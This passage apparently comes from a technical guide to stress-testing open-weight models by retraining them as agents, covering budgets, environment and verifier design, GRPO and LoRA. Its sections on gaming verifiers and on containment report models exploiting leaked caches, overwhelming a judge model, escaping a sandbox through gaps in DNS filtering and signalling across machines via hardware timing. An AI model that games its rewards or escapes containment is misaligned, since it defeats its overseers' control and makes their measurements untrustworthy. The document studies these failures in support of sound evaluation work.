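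After ten passes, the agent was also twice as likely to keep repeating one command until it ran out of rounds. Redesigning the workflow looks more useful for someone who has only one attempt, since it cut the average number of failures from 16.2 to 13.2.

All of these figures come from 36 challenges, so each challenge is worth almost three percentage points. The confidence intervals account for variation between attempts at the same challenges, but not for differences in the agent's performance on other challenges. Extra rounds also helped little on 200 harder, university-level challenges, where raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 cut the average number of failures only from 194.9 to 193.2.

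The study makes a strong case that evaluators should let an agent try repeatedly, because almost any attacker has the resources to do the same. It provides little evidence about what training can add, because Wei and colleagues left reinforcement learning, the source of most of Golubev and colleagues' gains, for future work.

### Testing at a low or a high budget

A low-budget test is cheap enough to repeat on every candidate, and it represents the largest number of people. If a few dollars of work makes the model dangerous, the evaluator has little need to run a larger test. A reassuring result is much less informative, because the test leaves out everyone who can spend more.

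A high budget reverses this. If an expensive, competent attempt fails to make the candidate dangerous, that is good evidence that many weaker outsiders would fail too. A successful attempt, however, does not show whether a hobbyist could do the same.

The effort the test imitates should arguably have an upper limit too. Someone with enough money and skill could train a comparable model from scratch, so keeping this candidate's weights private would barely slow them down. OpenAI assumes an adversary who falls just short of being able to do this.

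The limit is higher than the advertised price of a training run suggests. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of DeepSeek-V3, which excludes earlier research and experiments. RAND cites an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A test that spends several million dollars therefore still imitates someone whom the release would make more capable.

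Even a developer that could build a rival might not bother. Prime Intellect could afford two months on 512 advanced processors, but it still started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The sensible response is to test at several budgets and report the score at each. Thinking Machines says OpenAI's study leaves the relationship between an attacker's resources and the risk "poorly understood", and invites research into whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones. If they can, evaluators could use cheap runs to estimate what a company might achieve with a large budget.

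Until someone establishes that, the shape of the curve is informative. Wei and colleagues recommend giving the agent more attempts and more rounds until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. The same check makes sense for training. INTELLECT-3's scores were still climbing when Prime Intellect ended its run, so its final results don't show the most its base model could achieve. Even a flat curve only shows that the score has stopped responding to the part of the budget that the evaluator varied. For example, more compute may add nothing with a few hundred tasks but still help a good deal with several thousand.

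### When an honest company pays for the training

If a biology start-up outside METR's remit heavily retrained gpt-oss and published the weights, it would already have paid for the most expensive part of the training. Someone with bad intentions could then download the improved model and adapt it for harm on a small budget.

Prime Intellect has already done most of what this case requires, though for a general-purpose model. It took Z.ai's weights for GLM-4.5-Air, trained them at a scale few individuals could afford, and published the new weights together with the training software and environments. The training material included 29,300 problems in sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology. The new model outscored Z.ai's own finished version on all six reported benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge, including one set of programming problems on which it scored 69.3% against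 61.5%. These benchmarks do not measure how well the model works as an agent, and nothing suggests that it is dangerous. But the example shows that a company can have good commercial and scientific reasons to do this work and give away the result.

Wallace and colleagues recognise that training for harmless goals, such as general science or security skill, can also produce harmful capability, but their adversary still has to pay for all of the training. If an honest company does some of the training and releases the result, an outsider with very little money can build on it. The hobbyist's $36 then comes on top of perhaps $1.5 million of computing, if Prime Intellect's cluster ran continuously at an illustrative two dollars per processor-hour.

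A developer could object that it cannot be responsible for every company that builds on its model, and that the start-up should test its own release. That would be a fair division of work if start-ups reliably ran such tests. The developer could also argue that the start-up might have used another open-weight model, unless the developer's candidate is clearly the best available.

An evaluator can train the model in two stages. The first uses a company's budget and only material that an honest company would want, such as ordinary software or laboratory-planning tasks. The second removes any remaining refusals and adds a small amount of training in the domain of concern. The evaluator measures the model's capability in that domain after each stage. A large increase after the first stage would mean that the safety of the release depends on the restraint of companies that intend no harm.

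### Why a budget in dollars goes out of date

The weights stay public for years, and during that time the same money buys more effective training. RAND estimates that better algorithms alone make the same computation about three times as productive each year. This estimate covers AI in general and may not hold for training agents. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as thin, but concludes that the method has probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI trained o1 and o3.

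An evaluator can use such estimates to restate a future budget in present terms. Suppose an outsider will spend *B* dollars *T* years after release. Let *p*₀ be the price of an hour on a reference processor today, *p*_T the price of the same amount of computing then, and *g* the yearly gain from better methods. To match that outsider with today's methods, the evaluator has to spend:

B_today = B × (p₀ / p_T) × g^T

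If *g* is 3 and prices do not change, $10,000 that an outsider spends two years from now is equivalent to $90,000 spent today. If prices also halve by then, it is equivalent to $180,000. These figures are only illustrations. Small errors in *g* grow quickly, so an evaluator would do better to calculate a range than to rely on one figure.

The formula covers only compute. Other parts of the budget can change suddenly when somebody publishes a collection of environments or a reliable training program, and Prime Intellect has published both. The release of a stronger open-weight model can also give outsiders better attempts to copy.

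New models change what a given budget can achieve with *any* public model, which evaluators should treat as a second, separate question. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a study of ways to build training environments automatically, three successive Qwen models with 27 billion parameters score 3.2%, 16.0% and 37.6% on the same benchmark before any further training. An outsider who picks the newest one starts with a much higher score without spending more. Newer models give outsiders less reason to use an older candidate, though they don't make it more capable.

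Dollar figures can mislead even on the day of publication. Wei and colleagues' eight hours cost up to $36 at the price they used, but $16 at two dollars an hour. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting hours on a named processor, the number and source of the tasks, weeks of expert work, days from start to finish, the software version, and any stronger models involved. Anyone can then work out the current price. The evaluator should also give the date up to which the budget is meant to represent outsiders, because a test that allows for two years of progress offers little reassurance in the fifth year.

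## Building the tasks and environments

In reinforcement learning, a model gets better at whatever its environments reward, so the evaluator's choice of tasks limits what the test can find. For example, OpenAI's 264 security challenges were not chosen to teach gpt-oss to judge how long a command would take, and the model did not learn to do so from them.

### One environment, step by step

A builder can turn the earlier example, the Python library that crashes when it opens an empty file, into an environment. The builder first finds the commit, or saved change, that fixed the crash and takes the version just before it. The builder then puts that version in a container, a sealed package of files and software that runs the same way on any machine, and installs the other programs the library needs. The builder must also remove anything that would reveal the fix, including the project's later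 history.

The bug report serves as the agent's instructions, and it has to match the tests. Suppose the maintainers fixed a crash by making the library return an empty list, and a test checks for that list. An agent that makes the library report a clear error instead has also fixed the crash, but it will fail the test. The builder can add the expected behaviour to the report or change the test to accept both solutions. Spelling everything out in the report makes the scoring fairer, but it removes some of the judgement that working alone requires.

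The agent also needs tools, at least a command line and a way to edit files. These should match the scaffold that the evaluator will use for the final measurement, or the model will spend part of its training learning habits that don't carry over. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, followed this rule when it trained its own coding model. Cursor made some exceptions, such as checking the model's tool calls more strictly in training than in the product, to make the model more precise.

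Tight limits on turns and time save computation, but they reward the model for hurrying. A limit of 30 turns would also have cut off many of the successful attempts that Song and colleagues collected.

When the agent submits its work, the verifier copies the changed library code into a fresh container, adds tests the agent has never seen, and runs them. The agent therefore cannot pass by editing the tests.

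Finally, the environment has to reset between attempts, because a repaired file or full disk left over from one can invalidate the result of the next. Cursor runs its environments in separate virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and can save a machine's disk and memory partway through an attempt. Its engineers can also use these saved copies to resume a long attempt after a hardware failure and to inspect the machine afterwards.

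Before any training, the builder should test the verifier on cases with known answers. The unrepaired library must fail, and the maintainers' fix must pass several times in a row, because some tests fail at random. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes a further check in which its developers altered correct solutions, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that should not, and looked at whether the verifier agreed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes "fuzzing" the verifier, which means running it on many awkward inputs to find its defects. For example, a verifier that accepts printed output as proof of success would reward a program that merely prints the right words.

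### Composing a set that trains autonomy

A thousand environments like this one would mostly teach a model to make small repairs. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart changes only 7 to 10 lines of code. The median is 181 lines in CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. CursorBench's instructions are also shorter and vaguer, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks.

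In one CursorBench task, a user complains that a program reports failure after three attempts although the later attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with the running service's logs, which are full of irrelevant warnings. The cause is a fault in a separate build tool, so an agent that settles on the first plausible theory will fail.

Builders can plant similar obstacles in simpler tasks, such as a package that won't install, a test that takes ten minutes, or an obvious fix that breaks another function. Training on these tasks can reward a model for noticing a mistake and recovering, which Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss did badly. The tools should vary too, so that the model doesn't learn only one set of commands. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on shared skills, so that what a model learns from one can help with the next.

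Long tasks create a further problem because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Composer 2 deals with this by summarising its progress and continuing from the summary. The reward for the whole attempt also applies to the summaries, so training favours summaries that keep what the agent needs later. Evaluators need some mechanism like this to test very long tasks.

The evaluator then needs separate tasks for training, for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop), and for the final held-out measurement. It is safer to draw these from different sources, because a random split of one collection can put faults from the same library in different sets, and those faults share code, conventions and often tests. For example, an evaluator could train on faults from public Python projects, validate on projects in other languages, and keep privately written tasks, such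 as restoring a broken server, for the final measurement.

Cursor's results show that the source of the final tasks matters a lot. Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, with further training on code and a large run of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reports it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | not reported | 61.3% |
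| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one percentage point above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, which most resembles the training tasks, the training added 25 points. Some of the difference may be due to Kimi K2.5 having less room to improve on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is easier. Still, an evaluator with only one held-out source of tasks could have reported either gain in good faith.

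### Which tasks teach the model anything

A group of attempts at one task teaches the model nothing if all of them pass or all fail. Suppose the model makes *G* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success. The chance that all succeed is p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate *p* | Mixed groups, *G* = 16 | Mixed groups, *G* = 64 |
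|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% |

Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. At that rate, almost every group of attempts still includes both successes and failures, so the reason is presumably that the model can learn more from harder tasks.

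Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to learn from very hard tasks. When the success rate *p* is tiny, the chance that a group of *G* attempts is mixed is roughly *G* times *p*, so the evaluator needs about 1/*p* attempts per mixed group, whatever the group size. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about a thousand attempts.

A task set's average success rate doesn't show how many groups of attempts at the same task will be mixed, with both successes and failures. If a model solves every task 20% of the time, 97% of groups of 16 attempts will be mixed. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the average is still 20%, but no group is mixed. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate on each task before training and publish the share of mixed groups afterwards. If every attempt failed in nearly all the groups, a flat score is weak evidence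 of what the model could learn. An outsider with more attempts or better-chosen tasks might get much further.

One remedy is to add easier variants of the task. The builder can name the faulty file, show the agent the failing test, or start from a half-finished repair, then remove the help as the model improves. If this raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, groups containing both successes and failures become about 35 times as common.

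Partial credit can give attempts different rewards even when none is complete. If five hidden tests fail at the start, the reward can be the share of those five that pass at the end. The builder should count only tests that failed at first, because otherwise an agent that does nothing is rewarded for the tests that already passed. But partial credit can teach a model to do the easy part and stop.

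A third remedy is to train the model on examples of successful work before reinforcement learning begins. This needs only one good attempt per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several with different outcomes. Cursor tested a related idea by giving three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code. Each copy then went through the same brief training on examples and the same reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after the extra training earned higher rewards. Three copies are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a weak result from reinforcement learning may be due to poor preparation.

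The right task difficulty changes during a training run. Cursor chose harder tasks in the later stages of training Composer 2. Its successor, Composer 2.5, began to solve most of its training problems, and Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, no choice of tasks would help much where the model almost never succeeds. Cursor found that training improved both Composer 2's average score and its best result out of several attempts, and Golubev and colleagues saw the same pattern. These results don't settle the question, but they suggest that a model can learn to do new tasks through training.

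### Leaked answers and broken tasks

An answer leaks when the agent can find the solution instead of working it out. The best-known leak in repair tasks is the project's own history, where an agent can look up the later commit that contains the fix. Other leaks are much harder to foresee. Cursor made some of Composer 2.5's training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program for the model to rebuild. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface.

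Leaks tend to show up as successes that come too quickly, or as rollouts in which the agent reads files unrelated to the fault. Cursor found both cases by using AI agents to monitor rollouts. An evaluator who misses a leak in the training tasks will probably underestimate the model, because training has made it better at hunting for answers rather than at repairing faults. Missing a leak in the held-out tasks will probably lead the evaluator to overestimate the model.

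The model may also have memorized the answer. The Composer 2 team notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. A model that has seen a test, or very similar tasks, typically does much better on it than on new tasks of similar difficulty. This makes it a good precaution to test on newer tasks, as Golubev and colleagues did, and their model improved on those too.

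Broken tasks are surprisingly common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) brings together several recent audits:

- OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% rejected correct solutions.
- OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.
- The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time.
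- A review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found problems in about 30% of its tasks.

A broken container can look like a very hard task, since the model scores zero on both. The evaluator can usually tell them apart by reading the rollouts, for example if every attempt meets the same installation error before the agent has done anything. When the cause is less obvious, the evaluator can ask a person who hasn't seen the solution to try the task. At SWE-bench Pro's rate of about 50 minutes per repaired or retired task, even a small team has time to fix a few hundred tasks.

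A benchmark can still accept wrong solutions after its developers repair the tasks that reject correct ones. The same audit found four tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 whose tests passed wrong solutions, and the repaired version had fixed none of them.

### When the model games the verifier

Reward hacking, or gaming, means earning the reward without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models given only the task description could game 323 of them (16%).

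That figure shows how many verifiers can be exploited, but training can make the problem worse, because it rewards each successful exploit and so makes the agent more likely to repeat it. During training experiments with Gaia2, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the work, causing it to accept bad answers. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

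*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how gaming grows over a whole training run, though on written medical and scientific answers rather than agent tasks. A weak judge model awarded points against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger judges checked the newly awarded points. The share of these points that were undeserved started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. Models of three sizes showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end.

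An evaluator can watch for this by separating two quantities, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does. Let p_G be the share of attempts that are truly correct and p_H the share that the verifier accepts wrongly. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the training reward follows their sum, and the gamed share of all accepted attempts is:

q = p_H / (p_G + p_H)

Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of attempts early in training and 60% later, while the share that are actually correct falls from 36% to 30%. The training curve shows improvement, but the model has become worse at the task, and *q*, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, has risen from 10% to 50%. To detect this, the evaluator needs a stricter verifier or a person to recheck a sample of the accepted attempts.

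*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zhong et al., 2026) describes a way to fix flaws in verifiers before agents exploit them. One model repeatedly attacks a verifier, and another repairs it after each attack. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, a loop run by the fairly weak Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rates of two stronger models from 76% and 61% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 39% to 17%. Evaluators need verifiers that withstand stronger attackers because the model being trained may become better at cheating than the model that checked the environments. A repair can also make a verifier so strict that it rejects honest work, so the method includes a check that the agent can still complete the task legitimately.

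A test suite can show that a repair works but not how the agent arrived at it, and some tricks leave no trace in the finished work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model was trained on software tasks, its success could still depend on shortcuts after known leaks had been removed. The researchers added a monitor that tracks what information the agent looks up and corrects the reward when a success seems to depend on a shortcut. A model could learn to get past this monitor too, so the evaluator should keep at least one check that has no influence on the reward.

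Task designers can also plant loopholes deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known loopholes into command-line tasks so that a program can record each time an agent uses one. Earlier work of this kind included bait such as a hidden file containing the solution. Planted loopholes give an exact count of how often agents use them, without relying on a judge, but they can't reveal tricks that nobody thought of. They are most useful as an early warning that a model has started to look for shortcuts.

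### Where environments come from and what they cost

Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public collection of environments, on 27 August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025). The company also pays bounties for new environments, including well-known benchmarks, AI research tasks and textbook questions. Any outsider can use public collections, so an evaluator has little excuse for leaving them out of the training set. But they are a poor source of held-out tasks because the candidate may already have trained on them.

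The commercial supply of environments has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell them, and reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent. A copy usually costs about $20,000, so two hundred would cost about $4 million. Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and of others worth more than a million dollars a quarter. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Few outside testers could spend that much.

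Exclusive rights to a set of tasks cost four to five times as much as shared rights. For this kind of test, the extra money is better spent on the held-out tasks, because they lose their value once developers train on them. Shared tasks are realistic for training, since outsiders could buy them too. At an illustrative price of $1,000 per shared task, a hundred held-out tasks would cost $100,000 with shared rights and $400,000 to $500,000 with exclusive rights.

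Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that AI companies should not spend much less than $500 on a task, because training on a bad task wastes computing. Mechanize expects that figure to rise about fivefold within a year. The company sells environments, so it has an interest in high prices. Its argument is also weaker for an evaluator, whose training runs are much smaller than a leading AI company's. For an evaluator, the greater risk is that bad tasks will make a dangerous model look harmless.

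Models now build many of the tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Its feature-deletion method needs only a working program with good tests, and thousands of public projects qualify. But quality is uneven. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people trying to copy a website often have a model write a buggy imitation that is useless for training. Even so, automatic construction should steadily reduce what an outsider has to spend, and an evaluator who uses the price of handwritten environments will overestimate the cost of an attack.

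### Keeping the trained agent contained

An agent in training tries many commands that nobody has reviewed. The danger is greater in this kind of test because the evaluator has removed the model's refusals and may be teaching it to break into computers.

Containment can be hard. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then began to require stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to generate their output.

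On 20 September, another model got out of its restricted environment during a training run. It was working on a search task, and its requests should have gone to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

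During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the isolated machines. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that some escaped by combining several software bugs, and that others passed messages between separate machines by manipulating hardware timing. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses.

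All of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning now uses stored web pages. The company keeps some outside connections that it needs to run and monitor its experiments. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Most open-weight candidates are weaker than the models that escaped, so an evaluator may not need all of these defences. But outside testers have also had problems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about AI agents attempting exploits on Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. For ordinary software repair, cutting off the internet has little downside, because the builder can install everything the agent needs in advance.

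A test that needs browsing loses more when a stored copy replaces the live web. In OpenAI's biology run on gpt-oss, adding a browser was one of the two main sources of improvement. With a stored copy, every attempt uses the same pages, another team can repeat the experiment, and the evaluator can remove published solutions beforehand. But the agent can find only saved pages. It can't create an account, query most live databases or read something published yesterday, all of which an outsider's agent can do. The result will therefore tend to underestimate what outsiders could achieve.

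The evaluator can get some idea of the gap by logging every request that the stored copy could not answer. If there are many such requests, a second measurement with limited live access may be worth the risk. Cursor sends its agents' internet traffic through a gateway with detailed rules about which requests may pass. An evaluator could train entirely offline, then use a similar gateway for a few closely watched final attempts at harmless tasks, and report both the offline and live scores.

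## Running the training and counting its cost

Once the tasks and verifiers are ready, the evaluator can start training. A run repeats a short cycle, often hundreds of times. Generating the model's attempts usually takes most of the computing time.

### One training step

At each step, the training program draws a batch of tasks, say 128, and has the model attempt each one 16 times. The 16 attempts at one task, called rollouts, form a group. They start from the same instructions in identical containers, but they diverge because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier then scores each attempt.

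If 4 of the 16 attempts to fix the empty-file crash pass the tests, the group's average reward is 0.25. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The program updates the weights to favour the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the successful rollouts over those of the failed ones, then draws new tasks and repeats.

Every token in a successful rollout gets the same credit, including the tokens of a wrong step that the model later corrected, so a single update reinforces some mistakes. This matters less over thousands of rollouts because useful choices appear more often in successes than in failures.

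The most common version of this update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is:

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then increases this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} Â_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Â_i ) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

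where ρ_{i,t} = π_θ(y_{i,t} | h_{i,t}) / π_old(y_{i,t} | h_{i,t})

- E is the average over tasks and their groups of rollouts.
- y_{i,t} is the *t*-th token that the model wrote in rollout *i*, and h_{i,t} is everything that came before it, including tool output.
- |y_i| is the number of tokens the model wrote in that rollout. Tool output does not count, because the model did not write it.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_old is the version that generated the rollout.
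- ρ_{i,t} is how many times more likely the current model is to write the token than the version that generated it.
- The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. Together with the minimum, it stops a token from contributing once the update has moved its probability far enough in the intended direction.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL measures how far the current model has moved from it, and β sets the penalty for moving.

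Researchers disagree about whether to use the penalty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a series of runs with β set to 0.001. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left the penalty out, as several large developers do. The penalty can keep a run stable, but a strong one would limit how far training can move the model, which is what an evaluator wants to find out.

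### What Cursor changed

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes several changes to this formula. Cursor dropped the division by |y_i|, which biases the length of the model's rollouts. With that division, a failed rollout of 100,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. This could distort training considerably, because agents' rollouts vary so much in length.

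Cursor also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Its reward includes small extras for coding style, brevity and the like, so rollouts can differ in reward even if all of them solve the task. Suppose all 16 succeed, and half score 1.00 and half 1.02. The raw advantages are ±0.01, but the standard deviation is also 0.01, so the division turns them into ±1. A group split evenly between success and failure also gets ±1, so the model would learn as much from a trivial difference in style as from the difference between a working repair and a broken one.

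Khatri and colleagues tried three ways of scaling advantages on mathematics problems and found little difference between them. The choice probably matters most when the reward has several parts. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by rewarding only success, since a pleasant coding style is irrelevant to a test of capability.

Stale samples are a harder problem. Agents' rollouts can take minutes or hours, and the trainer may have updated the model several times before one finishes. The model is then trained on output from an older version of itself. The ratio ρ corrects for this, but the correction becomes noisy as the two versions differ more. Cursor therefore sends new weights to the generation servers during rollouts, so that later tokens come from a more recent model.

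Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training programs, describes other controls. A program can discard rollouts older than a set limit, restrict how many can wait in the queue, or cap the weight that ρ gives to old ones. Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting the trainer run up to eight steps ahead of the generators.

Cursor also changed how it estimates the KL penalty. Let *r* be the probability of a token under π_ref divided by its probability under π_θ. Many programs estimate the penalty as (r − 1) − log r, which is steady while the two models are close but extremely noisy when they are far apart. Cursor uses −log r instead. The choice matters most in long runs, where the model has time to move far from its starting point.

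### Full training or adapters

Full training can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

For an original matrix W with *N* rows and *N* columns, B has *N* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *N* columns. The scaling factor α is fixed. The rank *r* is usually small, so A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W.

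Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. It attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. A rollout with one reward at the end supplies roughly one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for that model has about three million parameters. By the same count, a million agent rollouts would supply about a million bits, which should still fit in an adapter of that size.

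These experiments used only mathematics problems and models of about eight billion parameters. Thinking Machines also sells fine-tuning, so an independent comparison on agent tasks would be useful. Adapters can at least be trained on the largest open-weight models. LMSYS (2026) trained one on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in 12 hours raised its score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model. The test may have limited the length of the model's answers, in which case the gain is weak evidence of new ability.

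Adapters mainly save memory. For every weight it changes, the trainer must store a gradient, which gives the direction of the change, and running averages that help set its size. Full training therefore usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while training adapters needs only slightly more than running it. Adapters also cut the trainer's arithmetic by about a third, but they save nothing on generation.

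Training an adapter requires different settings from a full run. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was about ten times higher for adapters, and perhaps 15 times higher in runs of under a hundred steps. Adapters also did clearly worse when applied only to the model's attention layers. An evaluator who copied the settings of a full run could easily see no rise in the score and conclude that the model had little left to learn.

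Adapters are suitable for pilot runs and for imitating outsiders with little hardware. For the final run, an evaluator who has enough memory should probably use full training, as Cursor did, because nobody has shown that adapters match it on long agent tasks.

### What to do before reinforcement learning

Supervised training on successful attempts, which gives a weak agent a start, can take little compute. *SERA* (2026) reports matching DeepSWE, a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning, with 960 hours on H100 processors, including the time to generate the examples. That is about a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSWE.

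A candidate that is already a strong agent gains less from this. It may get worse by imitating a weaker agent, and there may be no stronger open-weight model to copy. Developers also combine the methods in more elaborate ways. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) trained one version of its office-work model on long tasks and another on shorter ones, merged their weights, and then trained the merged model further on a broad mixture of data.

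Continued pretraining trains the model to predict ordinary text, such as code or scientific papers, before it practises any tasks. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and later in passages of 256,000. If the developer filtered a subject out of the original training data, continued pretraining is the natural way to put it back. Adapters are a poor fit for this stage because a large body of text contains far more information than they can store.

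The evaluator needs to test the learning rate whichever method they use. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for full training, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 3 × 10⁻⁶. A rate that is too high can make the model lose abilities it already had, while one that is too low barely changes the score. The obvious way to choose a rate is to try several in short pilot runs.

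Less obvious settings, such as numerical precision, also matter. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the apparent limit on its success rate after training from 52% to 61%. A tester with the weaker setup would have mistaken a limit caused by rounding errors for the model's own. The same change made little difference once Khatri and colleagues had improved the rest of their method.

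### When to stop

The study by Khatri and colleagues offers the best available method for deciding when more training is pointless. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate on validation problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

*C* is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the success rate before training, and R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises.

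Suppose a model starts at 30%, the fitted ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) and *s* is 2. The curve then predicts 45% after 10,000 hours, 54% after 20,000 and 58% after 40,000. The evaluator can decide whether those last four points are worth doubling the budget.

Such predictions held up well over long runs. Using the first 50,000 hours of one run, the researchers closely predicted the success rate at 100,000 hours. They left out roughly the first 1,500 hours, where the curve fits badly. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points on the ceiling.

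But the ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. Different loss functions and batch sizes produced different ceilings, and some methods that looked better early on ended up with worse results. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the final result. An evaluator who chooses a method from short pilot runs may therefore pick the wrong one, and should run the two or three most promising methods for longer.

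Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics and some programming, with no tools or environments, and left agents for later work. They took their validation problems from the same collection as their training problems. With small batches, the model kept improving on the validation problems after its scores on other benchmarks had stalled. This is another reason to take validation tasks from a different source.

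Frequent checks add few rollouts to a training run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured its models every ten steps on 100 tasks, with four attempts at each, which makes 400 rollouts per check. Ten training steps of 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each produce 20,480 rollouts, so a check would add about 2%.

The number of steps a run needs varies widely, and longer, more varied tasks give a model more to learn. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, training on code repair usually levelled off after 40 to 50 steps with batches of that same size. The model received the relevant code and wrote a fix, without having to act as an agent, and its average score rose only from 41.9% to 44.3%.

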